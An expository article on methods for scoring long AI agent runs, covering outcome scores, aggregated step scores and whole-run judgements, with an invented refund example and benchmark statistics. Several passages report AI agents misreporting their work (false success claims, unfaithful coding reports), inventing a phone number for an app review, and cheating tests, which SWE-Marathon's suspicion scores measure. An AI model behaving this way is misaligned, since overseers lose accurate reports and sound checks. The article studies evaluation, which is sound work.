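# Scoring long autonomous agent runs: step-by-step judgements, final outcomes and overall ratings

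## Agent runs and three ways to score them

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code, which works towards a goal largely on its own. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe such a system as running in a loop, making one decision after another and determining for itself how to accomplish the task. A chatbot, by contrast, mainly answers what a user asks. Agents now write software, handle customer requests and carry out research, and a single job can take hours or days and leave a record of hundreds or thousands of actions. People then need to judge how well the agent did, for example to choose between two agents or to decide whether one is fit to handle customers' money. This is difficult because the quality of the result does not always match the quality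 of the work that produced it.

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the instruction to the point where the agent stops. For example, an online shop might have a support agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. Its instruction consists of the shop's standing rules and a customer's complaint. The model reads both, reasons for a few lines and calls a tool, such as a search for the customer's order. The shop's software returns the order, which completes one step. A step consists of an action (a tool call, a message or an edit to a file), the reasoning before it and the response it receives. The response joins the text the model reads before choosing its next action, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. The run continues until the agent declares itself finished or reaches a limit on time or cost. The full record of the steps is the transcript, which many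 papers call a "trajectory" or "trace".

Software around the model, usually called a harness or scaffold, keeps the loop going, executes the tool calls and passes back the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, points out that scoring an agent means scoring the harness and the model together.

### The end state and the agent's account of it

When a run stops, the condition of the files, databases or accounts that the agent worked on is called the end state. The agent has usually also written a final message about what it did, but that message may be false. For example, the agent may write "I have issued the refund" when the shop's payment records contain no refund. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent tells the traveller.

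Agents often misjudge whether they have completed a task. *CodeActionBench* (2026) describes agents that control robots by writing code and must judge whether they have succeeded from evidence such as camera images and contact sensors. A separate program checks the result, and the agents never see its verdict. Across three agent set-ups, with 75 attempts each, the agents wrongly claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents acting in physical environments, reports the opposite error. One model reached the required state in 399 attempts but failed to report that it had finished in 201 of them. Most of its later actions in those attempts were further navigation.

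Coding agents write longer reports, which leaves more room for error. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 work reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one case, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and announced that this ensured they would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's routine was discarding every command it should have executed. The percentage measures inaccurate reporting rather than failed work. It includes claims that merely went further than the evidence, and Yang and colleagues note that an agent can describe unfinished work accurately or give a wrong account of work that succeeded. An evaluator who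 accepts the final message without checking it is therefore scoring the report and learns little about the work.

### Why nobody reads it all

A person can remedy this by reading the transcript when a refund takes ten steps, but the runs that now interest evaluators most are too long for a person to read closely, if at all.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of a machine-learning paper that was not yet public and asked them to write their own paper. The agents had 120 hours, which the researchers later extended by 24. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for analysing transcripts, examines one of these runs in detail. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents to do parts of the job. Together they generated almost 13 million tokens, the words and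 word fragments that language models read and write. Reading that output once would take about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks, assuming roughly three quarters of an English word per token and 250 words a minute. The sub-agents produced 89% of the tokens, so a reviewer who followed only the main agent would miss most of the text.

Some runs are far longer. In August 2026 Anthropic had dozens of agents spend eleven days putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. They produced about six billion tokens, more than 400 times the output of the research run, and 13 million lines of Lean. The checker confirmed that the proof was right, so nobody had to read the transcripts to find that out. But their length made it hard to learn how the agents had worked. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes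 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, most of them chosen by Claude, the model that had done the work.

Evaluators have to deal with the number of runs as well as their length, because comparing agents takes many runs. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and harness on 20 large programming tasks, five times each, with limits of two to ten hours, for a total of 1,300 runs. The runs averaged 27.2 million tokens, and the longest reached 877 million. These figures count everything the model takes in at each call, including text it has already read, so they overstate how much a person would have to read. That person would still have 1,300 transcripts of several hours' work to review.

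Dubois and colleagues accept that reading every transcript in a large collection is impractical. They advise evaluators to read some in full, read only the start and end of others, and seek out suspicious cases, such as a success that took very few steps. Pilditch and colleagues add that few people have the expertise to do this reading, since an event may make sense only in light of another hundreds of pages away. Software can search what people do not read, but Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues warn in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that no single pass of automated analysis is sure to find everything that matters. The choice of scoring method therefore affects which parts of a run go unread.

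### Three methods

An outcome score depends only on the end state or the final product. In the shop, a program looks up the payment record and gives a 1 if the right customer received the right amount, and a 0 otherwise. Desai and colleagues score their programming tasks with hidden tests that check the files the agent leaves behind, so its commands and reasoning do not affect the score. People can also give outcome scores. Kirgis and colleagues asked the researchers who wrote the original papers to grade what the agents had written. Those grades (2 and 1 on a scale of 6) were outcome scores because they were based on the finished papers. Kirgis and colleagues analysed the logs separately.

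In the second method, a person, a program or a language model scores each step, and a formula called the aggregation rule combines these step scores into one number for the run. The rule may take their sum, mean, minimum or product. The choice matters because a run with one bad step and nine good ones gets a low score under the minimum but can still get a high one under the mean. Some developers train a model, called a process reward model, to score steps, and use its scores to train agents as well as to evaluate them. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, observes that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks grow longer, and that the field has responded by producing step-level signals.

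A whole-run judgement is one verdict or rating that a reviewer gives after considering the entire transcript, without computing it from step scores. The reviewer may be a person or a model judge, a language model that scores other models' work. *SWE-Marathon*, for example, gives each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1 in addition to its outcome scores. Desai and colleagues assigned the suspicion scores with the help of a model judge that had the full transcript and the test results. A score near 0 meant honest engineering. About 0.3 meant a first move towards cheating, such as opening a file that held the solution, and 0.85 or more meant that the submitted work contained a deliberate way around the tests.

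In practice, evaluators mix these methods. Anthropic outlines an evaluation of a refund agent in which code confirms that the refund went through and the ticket is closed. Further checks on the transcript require a call that verifies the customer's identity, a refund within a set limit, a confirmation, and a conversation of at most ten turns. A model judge assesses, among other things, whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Evaluators who mix methods still have to decide how much each part of the score should count, and whether a run passes if the refund is correct but the identity check is missing.

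### What the score is for

That decision depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Kapoor and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. An evaluator who wants to know what the agent achieved can look at the published app. But the log also shows that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's review process. An evaluator who wants to know how the agent behaved will want to count that against it, even though Apple accepted the app.

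Neither answer is enough to predict how the agent will behave next time. Kapoor and colleagues state that one success under favourable conditions can show that a feat is possible but is little evidence of how a typical attempt would go. A forecast needs repeated runs, and it also depends on whether every run must succeed or only one. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that three in a row all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. This agent would suit a programmer who can try three patches and keep the best, but not a shop that needs every refund to be right. Forecasting is harder for long runs because each repetition costs so much that evaluators can afford only a few.

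Evaluators do not always keep these purposes apart, though a score that measures results well can be a poor measure of conduct or reliability. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue that evaluators of agents must ask whether the system behaved correctly over time and within its constraints, rather than whether its output is correct. That seems right for a shop about to leave an agent unsupervised. It seems less right for the Fermat proof, where people mostly wanted a correct result.

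### Three refund runs

A small invented example will help test the methods. A customer tells a shop that a $48 kettle arrived broken. The shop's rules allow a full refund, but the agent must first check that the order is eligible, which means that the purchase is recent and the shop has not already refunded it. This order is eligible. Three agents each handle the request in ten steps and issue the refund at step 10. A reviewer scores every step from 0 (a serious fault) to 1 (no fault).

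| Run | What the agent does | Scores for steps 1 to 10 | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Skips the eligibility check at step 4; everything else is in order | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | $48 |
| B | Fumbles early, corrects itself, then works cleanly | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | $48 |
| C | Works carefully until the last step, then enters the wrong amount | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | $84 |

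In run A, the agent finds the order, assumes that it qualifies and moves on. This is a procedural violation, which means the agent broke a rule about how to do the task, whether or not the result is right. Here the violation doesn't affect the outcome, because the customer was entitled to the money.

The agent in run B misspells the customer's name, opens an older order by mistake and starts reading the rules for exchanges. An impatient observer might have stopped the run at step 4, but the agent then notices that the items do not match, goes back, finds the kettle, checks eligibility and pays the correct sum.

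In run C, the agent does all the checks the rules require, and does them well. But at step 10 it swaps two digits, and the shop pays out $36 too much.

All three runs end with the same true message to the customer, "I have issued your refund." The reviewer does not mark this message. Which run was best?

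## The case for judging by the final outcome

Runs A and B both get full marks under an outcome score, and run C fails because the agent paid out the wrong sum. People who favour outcome scores accept this ranking, including the tie. The shop uses the agent to get correct refunds, so in their view it has little reason to care how many wrong orders the agent opened along the way.

*How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, a hamel.dev guide for people who build agents, also starts with the final outcome. It advises builders to treat the agent as a black box at first, write a precise success rule for each task and judge whether the agent met the user's goal. Once they know which kinds of task fail most often, they should examine individual steps to help explain why.

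### Many routes to one result

Outcome scores also leave the agent free to choose how to do a task. If a task involves ten independent choices with two acceptable options each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 correct ways to do it, before counting different orders. Listing them all is impractical, and an evaluator who lists only a few will mark agents down for using any of the others.

Anthropic reports this problem from experience in its January 2026 guide. Its engineers found that tests for particular tool calls in a particular order, which evaluators often want, are too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. They write that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* similarly recommends looser checks on the outcome, instead of enforcing a fixed sequence of tools, for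 complex coding tasks.

Someone still has to specify the right end state, and can get that wrong too. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the traveller a better solution than the expected one. The airline might have preferred the expected solution. The principle that "the user wants the result" is harder to apply when the customer and the company that deploys the agent want different results.

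Other errors are more mundane. The same model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results. A researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some results could not be reproduced exactly because they depended on chance. After Anthropic fixed the errors and gave the model a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task to prove that a correct answer can pass. When an agent fails every one of many runs, Anthropic considers a broken task more likely than an incapable agent.

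### How a program checks a result

Final outcomes are easiest to judge in software. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, the agent receives a bug report from a real open-source project and edits the code. A program then runs the project's tests. The agent succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and it has broken none of the others.

Evaluators can score customer service agents by inspecting a database. In τ-bench (June 2024), a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to exchange an item or change a flight. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's or airline's database with the one that correct handling would have produced. The conversation can go differently each time and still lead to the same database.

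*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to *τ-bench*, added a telecoms setting in which the simulated customer can also act, for example by switching off a phone's airplane mode. Here the program checks a list of conditions on the final state, such as whether the phone has service. Before using a task, the researchers confirmed that a known solution satisfied every condition and that the problem remained until the last part of the solution was in place. A list of conditions lets the agent solve a task in more ways than a comparison of whole databases does, but it can miss harm that no condition covers, such as a second refund to another customer.

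Even these tests do not all score the outcome alone. Barres and colleagues let task designers add other criteria, including whether the expected actions appear in the transcript. The newest version, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, adds a banking setting that returns to judging success by whether the agent updated the database correctly, however polished the conversation sounds. The release also corrects older tasks in which outside auditors had found errors in the expected actions.

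Documents are harder to check because two good memos rarely contain the same sentences. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had bankers, consultants and lawyers write 480 tasks based on their own kind of work, each with one to ten criteria that a finished answer must meet. A model judge marks each criterion separately as met or not met. It is given the task, the output and a log of what the agent changed, but not the transcript. On 747 criteria that experts also graded, the judge's grades matched theirs 98.5% of the time. At that error rate, with about four criteria per task, roughly 6% of outputs would have at least one wrong grade if the errors were independent. Many of those errors would not change the verdict, since an output that misses two criteria still fails if the judge wrongly marks one of them as met.

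Some products have to be used before anyone can judge them. In *AgencyBench*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build things such as a playable board game. Their scripts open the game, click through it and record the screen. Model judges then score the code and the recordings from 0 to 10 against written criteria. On 50 tasks, the judges' scores came close to those of human experts, with a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

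The claim that an end state can be checked "the same way every time" holds fully for tests and databases. A model judge introduces some error, though Vidgen and colleagues' figures suggest it is small when the criteria are narrow and factual.

### One success or every success

The programmer who can keep the best of several patches and the shop that needs every refund to be right should look at different numbers, which have confusingly similar names. The programmer's number, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The shop's, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

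pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts is about 99.8% (1 − 0.2⁴), but its chance of succeeding all four times is about 41% (0.8⁴). To have a 90% chance of succeeding all four times, it would need to succeed on about 97.4% of single attempts. This is why El Filali and Bedar warn that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average looks strong.

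These formulas apply to one task at a time, and applying them to an average over many tasks can be badly misleading. Vidgen and colleagues ran every agent eight times on every task. The best one, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded in 24.0% of runs. If it had had a 24% chance on every task, it would have solved about 89% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, and almost none of them all eight times. In fact it solved 36.7% at least once and 13.4% every time. Most tasks were evidently too hard for it, but it could reliably solve a smaller group. A shop would learn much more from knowing which group its own requests fell into than from the average.

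The meaning of "Pass@k" can vary between papers. Li and colleagues use it for the share of tasks on which an agent earns at least 60% of the marks within k rounds of feedback. A simulated user tells the agent which criteria it missed before it tries again.

### One bit per run

The main weakness of a yes-or-no score is that it yields at most one bit of information per run, even when the run takes several hours and hundreds of steps. If an agent's true success rate is p and the evaluator makes n independent runs, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 20 runs at a 50% success rate, this is √(0.25/20) ≈ 0.112, or about 11 percentage points. The 95% interval is then roughly 28% to 72%, which includes the success rates of both a poor agent and a fairly good one.

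Precision improves only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes 80 runs. Comparing agents is harder still. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points between two agents, at the usual 5% significance level, needs roughly 1,600 runs of each. (Comparing the agents task by task on the same tasks can reduce this.)

These numbers are expensive to measure when runs are long. The best agent in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, cost about $72 per task. At that price, 20 attempts at one task cost about $1,450, and one pass through all 108 tasks costs about $7,800.

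Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested the practice of running each task once and publishing the result. They collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they picked. Scores still varied when they set the model to choose its most probable next token every time. Since papers often report improvements of two or three points, some of that reported progress may be noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a small p-value does not make a comparison based on one run each reliable, because the test may describe those two runs correctly but cannot show that the systems would differ again.

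Repeating the same tasks makes a score more precise only up to a point. Vidgen and colleagues had 3,840 runs of each agent, yet the 95% interval for the top agent was 20.7% to 27.3%, and they could not statistically separate that agent from the runner-up at 23.0%. They calculated the interval by resampling tasks, and most of its width comes from having only 480 tasks, so more runs of those tasks would hardly narrow it.

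The statistical objection doesn't matter much when the effects are large. Anthropic tells developers that 20 to 50 tasks are enough early in an agent's development, because each change tends to make an obvious difference. The objection matters more later, when two good agents perform about equally well and each run takes a day.

### Partial credit

A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is, according to Anthropic, meaningfully better than one that fails immediately, yet a yes-or-no score gives both a 0. Defenders of outcome scoring reply that evaluators can ask more questions about the same end state.

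This problem is acute on long tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, none of the models compared by task length completed any of the tasks that take a person more than 163 minutes, so a yes-or-no score could not rank them on those tasks. The benchmark therefore also gives partial scores, using an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. Its designers apply all the checkpoints to the final state, in no fixed order, so that agents can take different routes.

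Partial credit can also reduce the number of runs needed. Yes-or-no scores at a 50% success rate have a standard deviation of 0.5. If partial scores on the same task had a standard deviation of 0.25, twenty runs would measure their average with a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points, as precisely as eighty runs measure a 50% success rate. But the average partial score differs from the success rate, and the evaluator has to decide which one matters.

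Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, tried to reward both. They built a simulated software company, gave agents office tasks and assigned points to the checkpoints within each task. An agent's score is

0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if it passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0).

An agent that earns four of a task's five points scores 0.4, while one that earns all five scores 1, so the measure gives some credit for progress but more for finishing. The best agent completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% on this measure.

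*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses rubric trees to score agents' attempts to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each tree, developed with the paper's authors, breaks the replication into ever smaller requirements. The smallest, called leaves, number 8,316 across the 20 papers. A judge passes or fails each leaf, and every requirement above the leaves receives the weighted average of the scores directly below it. The score at the top of the tree is the score for the attempt.

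In the following invented tree, a paper has a main experiment with weight 3 and a robustness check with weight 1. Under each, the code has weight 1, a completed run has weight 1 and a matching result has weight 2.

| Branch | Leaf | Share of total score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | Code is correct | 18.75% | Pass |
| Main experiment | Experiment ran | 18.75% | Pass |
| Main experiment | Result matches the paper | 37.5% | Fail |
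| Robustness check | Code is correct | 6.25% | Pass |
| Robustness check | Experiment ran | 6.25% | Fail |
| Robustness check | Result matches the paper | 12.5% | Fail |

The main experiment scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5 and the robustness check scores (1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25. The overall score is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25)/4 = 0.4375, or about 44%, even though the agent has not reproduced any results.

Starace and colleagues accept that a rubric tree that checked only whether results matched would define success perfectly well, but they wanted scores to rise gradually as agents improve. Writing one rubric for these gradual scores took several weeks, and grading one attempt took an expert tens of hours, so they used a model judge, which cost about $66 per submission.

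Readers may mistake a partial score for a success rate. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu et al., 2026) extends the method to 93 papers from fields such as chemistry and photonics. It reports that the best agent averaged 59% of the marks but fully reproduced only 14% of the papers, with full reproduction defined as a score above 90%. Of 304 attempts that earned at least 80% on both of the early stages, building the scientific model and running it, only 53 passed that threshold.

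Partial scores can also change which agent looks better. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). On these figures, a customer who needs finished work should prefer Opus.

### Where partial credit becomes step scoring

A rubric tree combines many small scores into a weighted mean, as an aggregation rule does. It is still an outcome score as long as every leaf depends only on what the agent left behind. The checkpoints in *OSWorld 2.0* meet that condition. The leaves about code in *PaperBench* also meet it, even though they reward an intermediate product, because the code is part of what the agent submits.

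Xu and colleagues sometimes score steps as well as outcomes. Some of their checkpoints require the agent to have visited a certain page or asked the right colleague, and the program may look through the browsing history or the sequence of actions to check. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a test of personal-assistant agents, is a borderline case. Its checks use only observable evidence such as sent emails and stored files, never the model's reasoning, but some of them give credit for acting when an action was due, which the end state alone may not show.

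By contrast, *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gives an agent whose final file is correct the marks for earlier checkpoints too, such as reading the input data, even when the transcript lacks the expected evidence of them. That inference is plausible for reading a file, because a correct answer is hard to produce without the data. It fails for run A, where the agent reached the correct refund without checking eligibility, because a correct result can conceal that kind of violation.

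An evaluator can also mark run A down without reading transcripts by requiring agents to include the evidence in the product. Wu and colleagues do this for science. They rerun each submission from scratch on a clean system and score only what it generates there, and an agent that claims a calculation has settled on a stable answer must supply the record that shows it. The shop could likewise require every refund entry to include the reference number of an eligibility check. Run A would then fail on its end state. This works only for rules that the evaluator thought of in advance. The shop's software would also have to issue the number itself, since an agent could otherwise fill in the field without doing the check.

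## The case for scoring each step and combining the scores

A reviewer who scores each step doesn't have to predict which check an agent might skip. In run A, the reviewer sees the violation at step 4 and marks the step down, whatever happens to the refund six steps later.

### What step scores add

Step scores help to find the fault. The shop learns from run C's outcome score that a refund was wrong, and from the step scores that nine steps were sound and the tenth was not. Its engineers can then look at how the agent enters amounts and leave the rest alone. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that sorts each step taken by computer- and phone-operating agents into one of nine classes. For example, carrying on past an error message is a "missed correction", and undoing an earlier mistake is an "error correction". *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026)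 mentions another use, monitoring an agent while it works. A monitor that scored run A live could have halted it at step 4, before any money moved.

Step scores also yield much more data than one bit per run. Wan and colleagues had people mark every step of 278 runs as correct or incorrect, which gave them 5,634 labels, or about 20 per run. This doesn't make an estimate as precise as 20 times as many runs would, because the steps of one run resemble each other. An agent that has misread the customer's request will get several steps wrong for the same reason. If any two steps of a run have correlation ρ, then n runs of T steps contain as much information about the average step as

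nT ÷ (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent steps. For 20 runs of 20 steps and a correlation of 0.3, that is 400 ÷ 6.7, or about 60. This is still three times the number of runs, but it measures the quality of the average step, and the shop can't read a success rate off it.

For the shop, the main benefit is probably that scoring each step can reveal harm that doesn't show in the final result. For example, an agent might email a customer's address to the wrong person, delete the message and then pay the correct refund. The payment record would show no problem, so the shop would find the email only by checking the steps.

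Whether the reviewer marks down the skipped check in run A depends on the instructions. Wan and colleagues' annotators counted a step as wrong only if it harmed the final result or a later step used its wrong result. By that standard the skipped check is correct, because the order turned out to be eligible. In the nine-class scheme it would probably count as "off path", which carries a third of the penalty for a "wrong action". A reviewer who reads every step can therefore still miss a procedural violation if they judge each step by its effect on the outcome.

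### From mathematics to agents

Researchers first developed step scoring for language models in mathematics, where a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that feedback on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as feedback on steps, and needed less labelling. Getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's verify step by step*, had people label the steps of solutions to harder problems and trained a process reward model on the labels. This model picked out correct solutions better than one trained on final answers.

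Human labels are expensive, so later researchers replaced many of them with simulation. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. A model takes the solution up to a given step and completes it several times, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer. With eight completions per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 completions. *SCAN* points out that this score estimates the completing model's chance of succeeding from that step, not whether the step is correct. A strong model may repair a mistake, giving the faulty step a good score, while a weak model may fail after a correct step.

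Agents are harder to score by either method. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* describes human step labels for agents as prohibitively expensive and notes that reward models trained for one kind of task often fail on others. Simulation is awkward too, because each completion requires restoring the shop's software to its state after that step.

Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 aims to score steps using fewer resources. *AgentEvolver* (2025) gives a language model the whole run and its final score, and the model labels each step good or bad. This takes one call per run, but the final score may bias the labels. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the judge one action and the response to it, such as a user's reply or an error message, and takes the majority of several votes of +1, 0 or −1. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* computes step scores without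 a separate judge, by comparing a model trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward) with a reference version of the same model.

Researchers have also had to decide what counts as a bad step when an agent must explore. Unlike a false line in a proof, a failed guess can teach the agent something it needs, as when it guesses the name of a column in a data file, gets an error and then looks up the right name. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, found that general process reward models often penalize such steps in data analysis. They trained their own model to use three grades, so that a correctable failure during exploration ranks above an irrecoverable mistake. Similarly, the scoring rules in *All-in-One Memory* (2026) for agents that search a memory do not give a reasonable query the lowest score merely because it found nothing.

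Much of the evidence that step scores are useful comes from training. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on the outcome alone and others on the outcome plus step scores. Adding step scores raised success from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that calls tools to solve mathematics problems, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for one that operates a graphical interface. The second gain is small, and they measured it on tasks the agent had trained on. Even a large gain would show only that step scores help train an agent, not that their total is a fair grade for a run.

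### Seven rules applied to three runs

A training algorithm can use step scores one at a time, but an evaluator comparing runs A, B and C has to combine each run's scores. The choice of aggregation rule can reverse the ranking. In the table, a run has n steps with scores s₁ to sₙ.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ | 8.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | C, A, B |
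| Mean | sum ÷ n | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.83 | C, A, B |
| Minimum | lowest of s₁ … sₙ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | B, C, A |
| Product | s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ | 0.039 | 0.016 | 0.077 | C, A, B |
| Last step | sₙ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | A and B, C |
| Recency-weighted mean | w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ, with weights that grow by a factor of e^0.1 per step and add up to 1 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.79 | A, C, B |
| Gate | 0 if any score is below 0.3, otherwise the mean | 0 | 0.68 | 0 | B, A and C |

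Each run comes first under at least one way of combining the scores. Under the mean, run C comes first, although it is the only one that paid the wrong amount. It beats run A because its single bad score is slightly higher than A's and their other nine scores are the same. Run B comes last because its agent lost marks in seven steps, although it broke no rule and paid the right amount.

Using the lowest step score as the overall score suits work in which one mistake ruins everything after it, such as a proof. Ding and colleagues score mathematical solutions this way and choose the highest-scoring of eight. On average across four sets of problems, one model's single answers were right 66.7% of the time, the most common answer among eight was right 68.7% of the time, and the answer with the highest minimum was right 70.1% of the time. A perfect choice among the eight would have reached 75.7%.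 Simply taking the most common answer achieved more than half of the gain that came from using step scores. For agents, the minimum also penalises a mistake in full even if the agent fixes it at the next step.

Multiplying the scores makes most sense when they are probabilities. If each score is the chance that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones were, the product is the chance that the whole run is free of mistakes. The reviewer's scores in the refund example are grades of quality, so run C's product of 0.077 is not the chance that the run is free of mistakes.

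Scoring only the last step gives the same ranking as an outcome score here, because the refund happens at step 10. For the same reason, it misses the skipped check.

The recency-weighted mean in the table uses the weights from *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026), a method for scoring conversations turn by turn. Each turn counts about 10.5% more than the one before. Shil and Samui argue that a plain average is unfair to conversations that improve and too lenient towards those that get worse, so they also fit a line through the scores and add a multiple of its slope. With their settings, the full formula gives the refund runs scores of 0.88 for A, 0.86 for B and 0.67 for C, nearly closing the gap between A and B.

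The slope term means an agent could raise its score by starting badly. A run of ten steps that all score 0.9 gets 0.90. If the first step drops to 0.1 and the others stay the same, the run's score rises to 0.93, because the run now seems to improve.

An evaluator who uses a gate assumes that good scores elsewhere can't make up for some violations. The threshold determines which ones fail a run. At 0.3, both the skipped check and the wrong amount fail the run. At 0.15, only the skipped check does, and run C comes first again with 0.83. A shop might do better to list the violations that fail a run than to rely on a number. Shil and Samui apply a milder gate to single turns. In one of their examples, a chatbot says that skipping breakfast slows the metabolism and later says it doesn't. The later turn would have earned 0.615 for relevance and consistency, but the contradiction caps its score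 at 0.40.

### What happens when runs get longer

The three refund runs all have ten steps, so they don't show how length affects a summed score. If the agent in run B had added two pointless but harmless steps, each scored 0.9, the run's total would have risen from 6.8 to 8.6, higher than either of the other two. Training an agent to maximise this total therefore rewards it for adding such steps.

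The mean removes that reward, but the longer the run, the less one disastrous step lowers the score. If run A had n steps, with one scored 0.1 and the rest 0.9, its mean would be 0.9 − 0.8/n. That is 0.82 for ten steps, 0.892 for a hundred and 0.8992 for a thousand, though skipping the check is just as serious in all three cases.

The product of the step scores falls towards zero as a run gets longer, even when every step is excellent. A hundred steps at 0.99 give 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, about the same as ten steps at 0.9 (0.35), and a thousand steps at 0.99 give about 0.00004. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores, corrects for length, but a single bad step then again matters less as the run grows.

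Minimums and gates work poorly on long runs because reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly fails 1% of sound steps, a faultless run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of failing. Recency weights can instead let a flawed run pass. With Shil and Samui's weights, the last ten steps of a long run carry nearly two thirds of the total weight, so a violation in the first hour of a day's work would barely affect the score.

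Wan and colleagues chose the mean with length in mind. When they use their judge for training, the reward for a run of N steps is

run score + 2 × (sum of step scores ÷ N),

where the run score is a separate verdict on how well the agent completed the task. They average the step scores so that a longer run earns nothing extra. The price is dilution. A wrong action scores −0.15, which takes 0.03 off the reward in a run of ten steps and 0.003 in a run of a hundred.

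In one test, on presentation software, adding the step term raised the trained agent's success on new tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. This 5.2-point gain is encouraging but not decisive, because repeated training runs in Wan and colleagues' experiments varied with a standard deviation of about 2 points, which gives the difference between two single runs a standard error of about 2.8. They also tried giving each step its own reward on top of the shared one, and found no consistent gain. They set the weight of 2 before training and tried no other value.

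*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) also takes a mean but treats length in the opposite way. A model judge rates each action of an idea-generating agent from −1 to 1, and each action left unused within the agent's limit counts as −1. If an agent may take ten actions, takes five and averages 0.5 on them, its score is (5 × 0.5 − 5 × 1) ÷ 10 = −0.25. This rule may be reasonable when the purpose is to explore widely, but it would reward a shop's support agent for taking more actions than it needs.

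Other systems change what goes into the score. Wang and colleagues reward each step with the run's outcome plus the average of the judge's votes on that step. They never compute a total for the run, so its length doesn't enter the formula. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses solutions that are fluent at every step but still wrong. It shifts the step-based scores of all the wrong solutions so that they average zero, which means wrong solutions as a group get no bonus for style. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) replaces numerical scores for single steps with a grade for the finished run, based on a weighted list of criteria.

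### Step scores that add up to the outcome

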